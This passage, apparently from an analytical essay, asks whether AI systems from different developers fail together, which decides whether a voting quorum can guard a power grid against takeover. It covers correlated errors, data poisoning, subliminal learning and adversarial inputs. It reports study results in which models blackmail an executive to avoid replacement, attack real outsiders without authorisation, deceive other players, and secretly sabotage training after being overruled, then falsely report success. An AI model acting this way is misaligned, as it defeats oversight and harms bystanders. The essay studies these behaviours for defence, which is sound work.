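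Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared failures too, and about half of the faults involved more than one program.

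Many of the shared faults were subtle. One part of the task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students calculated the angle at one of the points but forgot that both 0 and 180 degrees indicate a line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Critics objected that students are not professional programmers. Knight and Leveson had anticipated this, noting that the participant with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as the others. Bishop questions the task instead. The interceptor program combines many conditions with "or", so a mistake about one condition can affect the output only when all the other conditions are false. Mistakes in different programs therefore surface on the same inputs, even if the mistakes are unrelated.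 Bishop suggests that this may make the task close to a worst case.

Other experiments in Bishop's review had little of this effect, but their programs still failed together. In a NASA experiment with 20 versions of navigation software, a majority vote among three versions reduced failures only fourfold on average compared with a single version. Some programs failed together because of different faults. Two such faults affected the part of the software that detects broken sensors, so they both tended to cause errors when a sensor's status changed. AI systems on a power grid could likewise make different mistakes about the same failing transformer within the same minute.

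*Modelling software design diversity* reports that voting gave about a tenfold improvement on average in Knight and Leveson's experiment, although some groups of three programs were considerably less reliable than some single programs. The improvement was about thirteenfold in a later experiment with flight-control software, which had stricter testing and fewer shared faults. Knight and Leveson concluded that redundancy may well be useful but that nobody should calculate its benefit by assuming that the programs fail independently.

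### What happened when AI wrote the versions

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents instead of students. Each of 23 models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 (both since superseded), wrote the interceptor program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on the million further inputs.

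More than half of the programs (27) never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures had been independent. Comparing this nearly fourfold excess with the students' tenfold one is misleading, because about three quarters of the 115 expected coincidences come from one very bad program. It failed 10,469 times, so it would often have failed alongside others by chance. Among the 17 Rust programs alone, there were 419 coincident failures, compared with about five expected by chance.

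One mistake in geometry explains most of this. The program has to find the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. Changing the agent or the programming language did not reliably prevent the mistake. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

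Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined the 48 programs into every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the share that never failed rose from 56% to 68%.

Most of the fall in the average, however, came from outvoting the one very bad program. That program contributed 218 of the 387 failures, and the remaining 169 fell only to 131. Voting cut the worst case from 10,469 failures to 419 but could not reduce it further, because in many groups at least two of the three programs had the same geometrical fault. Redundancy therefore gave good protection against one exceptionally bad system but very little against the most common mistake. Ron and colleagues tested only one specification, and one fault dominated the results, so a different task could easily have given different figures.

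A broader study had similar results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five programming languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. A single program passed every test 88% of the time on average, compared with 90% for a majority vote among three programs and 91% for a majority vote among five.

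To separate the effect of correlation from the quality of the programs, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much the same programs would have gained from voting if they had failed independently. Voting achieved 43% of that gain with three programs and 44% with five, but only 27% and 24% when all the programs came from one model. Switching between programming languages helped a little, and rewording the instructions hardly helped. The choice of models mattered most, and with five programs the best-matched pair of models achieved 69% of the gain expected from independent failures.

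The programs' failures were also more strongly correlated on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted values. This is a problem for a power grid, because operators most need independent judgement in unusual conditions. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the programs and found that even those that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying fault.

No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone passed every test 98% of the time, while the most reliable pair, which included it, reached 97%. For ordinary software, this is a good argument for using the best model alone instead of having several models vote. The argument is weaker for takeover risk, because an operator cannot tell in advance which system is uncompromised and so cannot simply rely on that one.

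These experiments concern programs that AI systems write, but a quorum relies on the systems' own judgements. The limited evidence on judgements shows a similar pattern. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model had to interpret a teammate in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Depending on the model, all three were wrong together 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

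*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a floor similar to the one Eckhardt and Lee derived. All 67 models in the study got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, about 5%, so no vote among them could have been right on those problems. The expected share, calculated from the average correlation between pairs of models, is about 2%. Checking systems two at a time can therefore miss much of the risk that all of them fail together.

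### Accidents and adversaries

Redundancy usually helps against accidental faults, but much less than it would if the faults were independent. As a rough illustration, suppose that the five systems on the grid got the same 44% of the possible gain as Nogueira and colleagues' mixed programs. The quorum would then cut the risk from 10% to about 6%, instead of to 0.86%. With the 24% for programs from one model, the risk would be about 8%. These figures are not forecasts, because there is no particular reason to expect hidden aims to be correlated to the same degree as coding mistakes, but they suggest that the 2.5% risk calculated with a 2% common cause could be optimistic.

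Measuring directly how often two systems fail together can take far more tests than measuring how often each one fails. According to *Modelling software design diversity*, it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together less than once in a million uses. Without assuming independence, showing this with the same confidence takes about 4.6 million tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures have to be extremely rare.

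Such tests also have to resemble the conditions of real use, which an adversary can change. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, inputs arrive at random and hard ones are rare, but an attacker can send only hard ones. In the example where 1% of inputs defeat half of all versions, a majority vote fails on 0.5% of random inputs but on 50% of the inputs a well-informed attacker would choose. The difference is larger in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, where the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs in a million. Failures that rare would escape most testing, but anyone who knew about the mistake with circles and could choose the inputs could make those groups fail every time.

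Against an attacker, the average difficulty of inputs therefore matters much less than the difficulty of the worst input the attacker can find. An intruder with copies of the five models, or of similar ones, could privately try millions of false grid readings and use only one that leads at least three of the models to approve the same harmful action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that mixing models from different companies does not remove this danger, since some attacks work on many models and poisoned data can reach all of them through shared sources.

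Diversity can still make an attacker's work harder. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that the basic lessons of the probabilistic models carry over to security, though they note that many people consider redundancy without diversity useless against systematic attack. An attacker has limited time and knowledge, and may never find a weakness that enough of the systems share. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, describe a system that sent suspicious files to several different antivirus programs. It detected 98% of 7,220 malicious files and did better than a single antivirus program in 35% of cases. But the test used a fixed collection of malware, which is easier to catch than an attack designed and tested against that particular combination of programs.

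The evidence from coding mistakes is even weaker when the AI systems are the adversaries, because a compromised system can choose when to fail. Five models could share an unintended aim even if their ordinary errors, such as mistakes in geometry, were only weakly correlated.

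## Do AI models from different developers make different mistakes?

The experiments on redundant code mostly tested programs written by AI models. In a quorum, the models themselves would vote on each action, so the quorum's value depends on how often models from different developers misjudge the same case. Most of the evidence on this comes from exam questions, where researchers can see which ones each model got wrong and which wrong answer it chose.

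### Measuring shared mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because good models agree whenever they are both right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82% by chance. For two models that are right half the time, the figure is 50%.

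One solution is to look only at the questions that both models get wrong, and count how often they pick the same wrong answer. If a question has four options, two models choosing among the three wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. With ten options, they would agree a ninth of the time.

Another solution is to correct for the matches that accuracy alone would produce:

(observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches)

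If the two 90% models had matching results on 91% of questions, their score would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means that they match only as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they are always right and wrong on the same questions. When two models are equally accurate, this score equals the ordinary correlation between their errors, which was 0.18 for the five systems with a 2% common cause.

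### Two large comparisons

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the first method on two public leaderboards. The company Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford University's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

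Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models predict more agreement. On HELM, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points, while having two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy added more than 13, regardless of developer. On Hugging Face, the same developer added about 7 points and high accuracy about 5. An operator who buys the best model from each of several companies may therefore get models whose mistakes are unusually similar.

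On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, but someone who bought both would in effect have been using the same model twice.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a refined version of the second method. Their measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty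 explains the trend.

They also tested AI judges, models that mark other models' answers, in this case without an answer key. Nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. But the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

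Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their explanation is that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. This is a problem for the design in which one system runs the grid and others check it, because a checker is most likely to miss the errors it would have made itself.

### Newer models

Both studies tested older models, such as Llama 3.1. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be more alike. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three developers' models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases where the correct choice was known. Each was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Each model's error rate was about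 8%, so when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. For these three models, it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or 1.4. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could never raise it above 1 / 0.56, or 1.8. The formula measures the statistical evidence in the votes and doesn't predict how often the majority will be right, but voting also raised accuracy only slightly, from an average of 92% for the individual models to 93.3% for the majority. In 300 cases from a dataset about the safety of AI answers, the majority was right 68% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for the individual models.

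A vote among many models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among fifteen models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models was right. But the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

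### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting is closer to what a grid operator needs, because the answer is unknown when the models give their judgement. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between the errors of any two models was between 0.74 and 0.82. All the questions had already been settled, but leaving out those whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro concludes that the three models act like a single forecaster with some noise.

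That conclusion is too strong because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome, so errors can be correlated even when forecasts are unrelated. If two people each independently answered every question with a random number between 0 and 1, and half of the events happened, the correlation between their errors would be 0.75. The figures of 0.74 to 0.82 are thus compatible with a good deal of independence.

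*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compares models' forecasts directly. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, even though three different companies built them. Grok 4's forecasts differed more. The paper also looks for the best combination of five forecasts, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best score by 1.7 points, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself. Forecasts can also be similar because they are right, so this is evidence about redundancy more than about shared mistakes. It does suggest that some developers' models are much closer substitutes than others.

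### The dispute over the baseline

Any claim that models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the baselines in both large comparisons are too simple because they ignore question difficulty. Nikhil Garg also co-authored the study by Kim and colleagues.

The objection follows the logic of Eckhardt and Lee's theory of redundant software. If some questions are harder than others, even unrelated models will be wrong together more often than we would expect from their accuracy alone.

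Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty from the AI models' answers. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

But estimating question difficulty from the models' own answers can also hide real similarity. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the method can't distinguish it from a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated, though they probably have much of their training in common. The similarity emerged when the researchers added models from other developers. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

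On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters. These seemed to reflect the models' developers and families, and neither accuracy nor strength in particular subjects explained them. Jo and colleagues conclude that some shared structure among these models is real. They leave the question open for HELM, whose models may be too similar to show what they have in common.

In other studies, which measured difficulty without using the same models' answers, difficulty explained much less of the correlation between errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each question, 100 people had given answers. Their majority answer counted as correct, and their disagreement indicated difficulty. Nine models from seven families were right 72% of the time by majority vote, compared with about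 94% if their errors had been independent at each level of difficulty. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall caused by correlation, or 13.5% with a finer scale. Hossain and colleagues used small open models to estimate difficulty. Adjusting for it left the average correlation among six leading models at 0.47 on one dataset and reduced it from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other.

These results weaken the objection but do not refute it, because a question that is easy for people or small models may still be hard for a leading model. Matching wrong answers are also hard to interpret. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) notes that models tend to favour options in certain positions, so two unrelated models would pick the same wrong option more often than if they chose at random. GPT-4.1 and Claude models still seemed to share some confident errors when compared with a baseline that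 kept each model's preferences, but the sample of 46 questions was too small to be conclusive.

For a quorum, this dispute matters largely for choosing a remedy. If three of five models approve a harmful action, the damage is the same whether they had similar training or the case was hard. The operator needs to know how often at least three are wrong together, and that number doesn't depend on the baseline. But if the models err together because cases are hard, replacing one supplier with another will achieve little, and the operator would do better to give the models clearer evidence or send hard cases to people. If similar training is the cause, models with different training should help.

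### Choosing models that differ

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models will fail separately. They gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, and compared the answers using a file-compression program. Such programs shorten text by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two models' answers compress much better together than apart, they have patterns in common. They also removed the effect of how often each character appears, leaving only similarities in the order of the text.

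They then gave the models questions from ten benchmarks and measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. This score averaged 0.167 among the most alike pairs and 0.086 among the least alike, which is 48% lower. The pattern held on all ten benchmarks after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. Choosing models only because their answers differed in meaning would barely have reduced shared errors, since the score was 0.141 for the pairs with the most similar answers and 0.139 for the pairs with the least similar.

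The result is promising, but it depends on the correction for character frequencies. Without it, pairs of models that differed more had slightly more shared failure. The study compared existing pairs and did not test whether a group chosen this way makes better decisions. Its baseline allows for wrong answers that many models choose, but it calculates the chance that both models are wrong from their overall error rates. Questions that are hard for both models may therefore account for part of the scores.

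Another option is to mix strong and weak models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%, but GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. The small models' errors were more independent partly because they made many mistakes that the leading models didn't, and on a grid such models might also be easier to deceive.

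### Mistakes and motives

These studies are most relevant to uncompromised systems that misjudge a proposal. Suppose each of five such systems wrongly approves 8% of harmful proposals. If their errors were independent, a quorum of three would approve about 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.56, it would approve roughly 5% if a few proposals fooled all five systems, and about 7% if the difficulty of proposals varied more gradually. Real proposals would come with measurements and arguments instead of a list of options, so the true figure could be quite different. Goel and colleagues restricted their measure to multiple-choice questions because free-text answers are still hard to compare reliably.

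None of the studies measured whether models would help to seize power. Exam errors, like coding mistakes, may be much more or much less correlated than hidden aims. If an employee secretly trained one company's model to serve a political faction, that model might still make almost the same exam mistakes as competitors without that loyalty. The exam results would then make the models look less independent than they are in their willingness to help with a takeover.

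## When does common training make redundancy illusory?

We can also judge whether five models would all help with a takeover by looking at how their developers trained them. Companies working separately could still give their models the same dangerous disposition, because they train on the same web text or on other models' outputs, reward similar behaviour, hire the same contractors, rely on the same tests, or use the same AI systems to help with development. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

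### The same web text

Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, mostly from the web. They then train it further to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse harmful requests. The pretraining datasets that developers publish overlap heavily. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that Common Crawl, an archive of the web, supplies 97% of the documents in the open dataset Dolma 3 and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb.

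This overlap could matter even if nobody tampers with the text. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in many unrelated ways. They cite research that traces the effect to internal representations of "evil" characters, which the model learned in pretraining. Models trained on the same stories may well learn to represent the same characters. But those characters would emerge in every model only if the developers also made similar mistakes in later training.

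Someone could also plant text in models' training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding documents meant to make them behave abnormally whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the same holds for commercial models, a developer cannot rely on the volume of its data to dilute planted text.

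Later studies disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of poisoning grew as model size increased from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, and that it survived later training on clean data. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another. After later training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one about ten times larger kept less than 15%. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured a general loss of quality and found that larger models were more sensitive. These studies planted different things in fairly small models, so they do not settle what would happen to the models that might run a grid.

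The data-poisoning experiments show that a small amount of corrupted text can alter a model. They are weaker evidence that it would alter five developers' models in the same way, because the researchers put the text into their own training data. A real attacker would have to get it past each developer's filters, and each developer's later training might weaken its effect to a different degree.

### The outputs of other models

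AI models now write training data for other models, filter it, label which answers are better and judge the results, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. This data can pass hidden traits from one model to another. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it "subliminal learning". They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the owl.

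Cloud and colleagues concluded that this works only if teacher and student both started as copies of the same pretrained model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the explanation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If both models start with the same weights, training the student on the teacher's outputs tends to move its weights towards the teacher's, even on matters the outputs never mention.

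Two of the 2026 follow-ups support the original conclusion. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families. In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated questions, and students were trained on those answers. In the most successful version, a student with the same base model as the teacher improved from about 27% to 60% at counting letters. A student with a different base model went from 9.8% to 9.5%.

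Tang and colleagues found transfer between small models with different starting weights, data, sizes and architectures, but it was usually far weaker than between models with a shared base. With a shared base, 97% of students became likelier to name the target animal than any student in a control group, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. There were exceptions, including one rise of 61 points.

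A shared base mattered less in Tang and colleagues' second method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this signal was not well hidden, though, because the probabilities included those for animal names. When the researchers left those names out in a related test, almost nothing passed from a smaller model to a larger one.

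Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they trained a small add-on to the student's weights, a cheap and common technique known as LoRA, and not when they retrained all the weights. Feng and colleagues saw the same contrast. After training on the same 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained one. But more data strengthened the effect, and Tang and colleagues produced it with full retraining in a small model. The effect therefore looks real but sensitive to the training method.

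Ordinary prose may transmit more between models than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference passed between different base models through answers to everyday instructions, even after filtering. Later work attributed this to faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and AI judges could often spot.

For a divided grid, this route is most dangerous if five suppliers all adapt the same freely available base model and train on text from one teacher model. If the base models are unrelated, the risk is smaller but not zero. Most of these experiments tested harmless preferences, such as a liking for cats, and a disposition to help with a takeover might pass between models more or less easily.

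### Similar rewards

Models could also acquire the same disposition without any common data. If two companies both score their agents on whether they finish a task, both may unintentionally teach them to ignore limits that stand in the way. Researchers look for shared dispositions by putting different developers' models in the same scenario and comparing what they do.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an early comparison, tested sixteen models as an email agent at a fictional company. Each model had an assigned goal, and learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it with a model that had the opposite goal, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way to prevent the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok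 3 Beta did so in 80%. The rate was only 15% for GPT-4o and 9% for Qwen3-235B, and Llama 4 Maverick never did so until the researchers changed the instructions slightly. The number of likely blackmailers in a quorum of five could therefore have ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on which models the operator chose.

Newer models have diverged further on such tests. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 forum post, extended the scenarios to 22 models from nine developers. Five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in 0–1% of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 took lethal action in every run of one fictional scenario. The original scenarios had been public since 2025, so the low rates may partly reflect training on them.

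A more recent comparison followed an incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 122 cybersecurity tests with internet access. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports nineteen unauthorised actions in ten of those tests, seventeen by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model tried to attack software belonging to real people who were not involved in the tests.

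Researchers at the institute then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios with a similar temptation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 attempted an attack on outsiders in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Two other Anthropic models did so in 1% or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

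Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the cause is training that favours finishing the task. When they asked models whether the target of the original attack was real, every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that it was simulated, which would have justified carrying on. They call their evidence for this cause fairly indirect because they lacked information about how the developers had trained the models.

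The models differed in how often they held back and why. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than it looks. The others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they recognised much more often that the scenario was a test of their alignment, so they could behave worse outside a test.

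Each model's separate rate of misbehavior doesn't show how often models misbehave together. If Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra attacked independently, both would attack in about 19% of scenarios (0.60 × 0.32). But the same two rates are consistent with a joint rate anywhere from 0% to 32%. The joint rate matters more for a quorum than either rate alone, and evaluators can calculate it by testing every model on the same scenarios.

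A model's developer is also a poor guide to its behaviour. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four developers play a game in which one player knows which of four rooms is harmful and can warn the others or mislead them. They counted a run as deceptive if that player neither warned nor helped the others, even if it simply stayed silent. The deception rate ranged from 59% to 100% among Anthropic's models and from 6% to 90% among OpenAI's. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived in every run, so any group of five that included all three would have a deceptive majority in that situation, even though the three come from two companies. But deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when the researchers told all the players that one of them knew which room was harmful.

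### Contractors, tests and AI that builds AI

Several developers may pay the same outside firms to write examples or rate answers. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate such contractors, though researchers have studied this less than corrupted web text. In their experiments on both pretraining and later training, the number of corrupted examples mattered more than their share of the data. This suggests that an infiltrator would not need to control much of a contractor's work, but it does not show how hard infiltration would be.

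Open materials create similar links without any contract. For their experiment, Hu and colleagues combined Alibaba's Qwen3 architecture, the FineWeb dataset, a training recipe modelled on OLMo 3's, and preference data that Anthropic had released. Another team could make the same choices and produce a closely related model without ever contacting Hu and colleagues.

Common tests pose a subtler problem. Developers tend to fix the faults that tests reveal, so models that have passed the same tests may retain the same undetected faults. Järviniemi and colleagues used Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, in comparing several companies' models, as did Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Using the same tool makes results easier to compare, but a blind spot in it could lead people to trust every company's models too much.

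Lynch and colleagues also tested AI systems in the role of helping to build other AI. In their scenario, an agent manages a training run for a fictional project whose team plans to remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent has objected, and the team has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 trials while presenting the work as legitimate. In one trial, it replaced a file so that the training removed nothing, then reported that the training had finished without errors. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change in one of 20 trials, and ten other models never did so in a combined 200 trials.

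Open interference, in which a model altered or halted the work without permission but told the team, was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 10, DeepSeek V4 in 8 and GPT-5.5 in 7. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these results, because 20 runs is a small sample and the researchers had refined the scenario on only some of the models. The scenario also did not test agents' ability to train their own aims into a new model, which is much harder than blocking a change. Still, a single agent that helped train all five models for a grid could become a common cause of failure, even if the five companies had nothing else in common.

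### Techniques that fail under the same conditions

Developers may also use similar techniques to make their models safe, and those techniques may all fail in the same circumstances. Combining several of them would then add little protection.

Dung and Mai compare seven techniques. Training with human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's answers, and training with AI feedback uses another model's ratings. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into parts that weaker models can learn.

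The table lists seven conditions, with "Yes" where a condition could make one of these techniques fail. Developers may refuse to spend the extra money or accept worse performance. Capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. Models may collude. Narrow training may cause broad misbehaviour. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing one. Good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations.

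| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Hard to judge | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
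| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai conclude that the techniques share a concerning number of failures. This conclusion depends heavily on the first three rows, which contain 17 of the 27 entries marked "Yes". The techniques in those rows are similar, since each trains a model on feedback about its answers. Among the other four techniques, only cost and poor carry-over threaten more than one.

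Some of the entries are also uncertain. In their text, Dung and Mai list capability growth as a failure condition for Scientist AI and say that deception and collusion could affect iterated amplification. If the table matched the text, capability jumps, deception and collusion would each threaten two of those four techniques as well. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and changing a few judgements clearly changes the results.

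The first rows matter most in practice because training with human feedback is now standard, while Scientist AI and iterated amplification have yet to produce a leading model. Five developers that all rely on human feedback face the same five conditions, however separate they are otherwise.

The five models can be exposed to the same condition without all failing. In the earlier example of flawed training methods, a quorum still reduced the risk from 10% to 6%. Dung and Mai's table identifies possible common causes but gives no probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how much protection they remove. It also compares techniques that a developer might combine on one model, whereas a grid operator could look for suppliers that use different techniques. For instance, debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, poor carry-over, though nobody has yet shown that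 debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

### When two systems count as two

No two systems will be completely separate, since nearly all of today's models learn partly from the web. A workable test of independence should focus on links through which one flaw, person or AI system could plausibly compromise both. The table covers training, but the systems also need separate operators, hardware and sensors.

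| Two systems should not share | What an outside auditor could check |
|---|---|
| A base model | Records of each model's origin, and unusual similarities in their outputs |
| A model that wrote, filtered or graded their training data | Logs of which models the developers used at each stage |
| Data or contractors for later training | Contracts, and overlap between the datasets |
| A reward model or scoring system | The scoring code, and what it rewards when a task conflicts with a limit |
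| People or AI agents able to alter both training runs | Access records, and whether the files used match the approved ones |
| The same tests as their only safety check | Results on new scenarios that neither developer has seen |

The table omits overlapping web text because a rule against it would disqualify almost every pair of systems. An auditor can instead search both datasets for suspicious material and treat the remaining overlap as a common cause of failure that the operator has to allow for. The operator also has to allow for similar safety techniques, since few suppliers offer an alternative to training with feedback.

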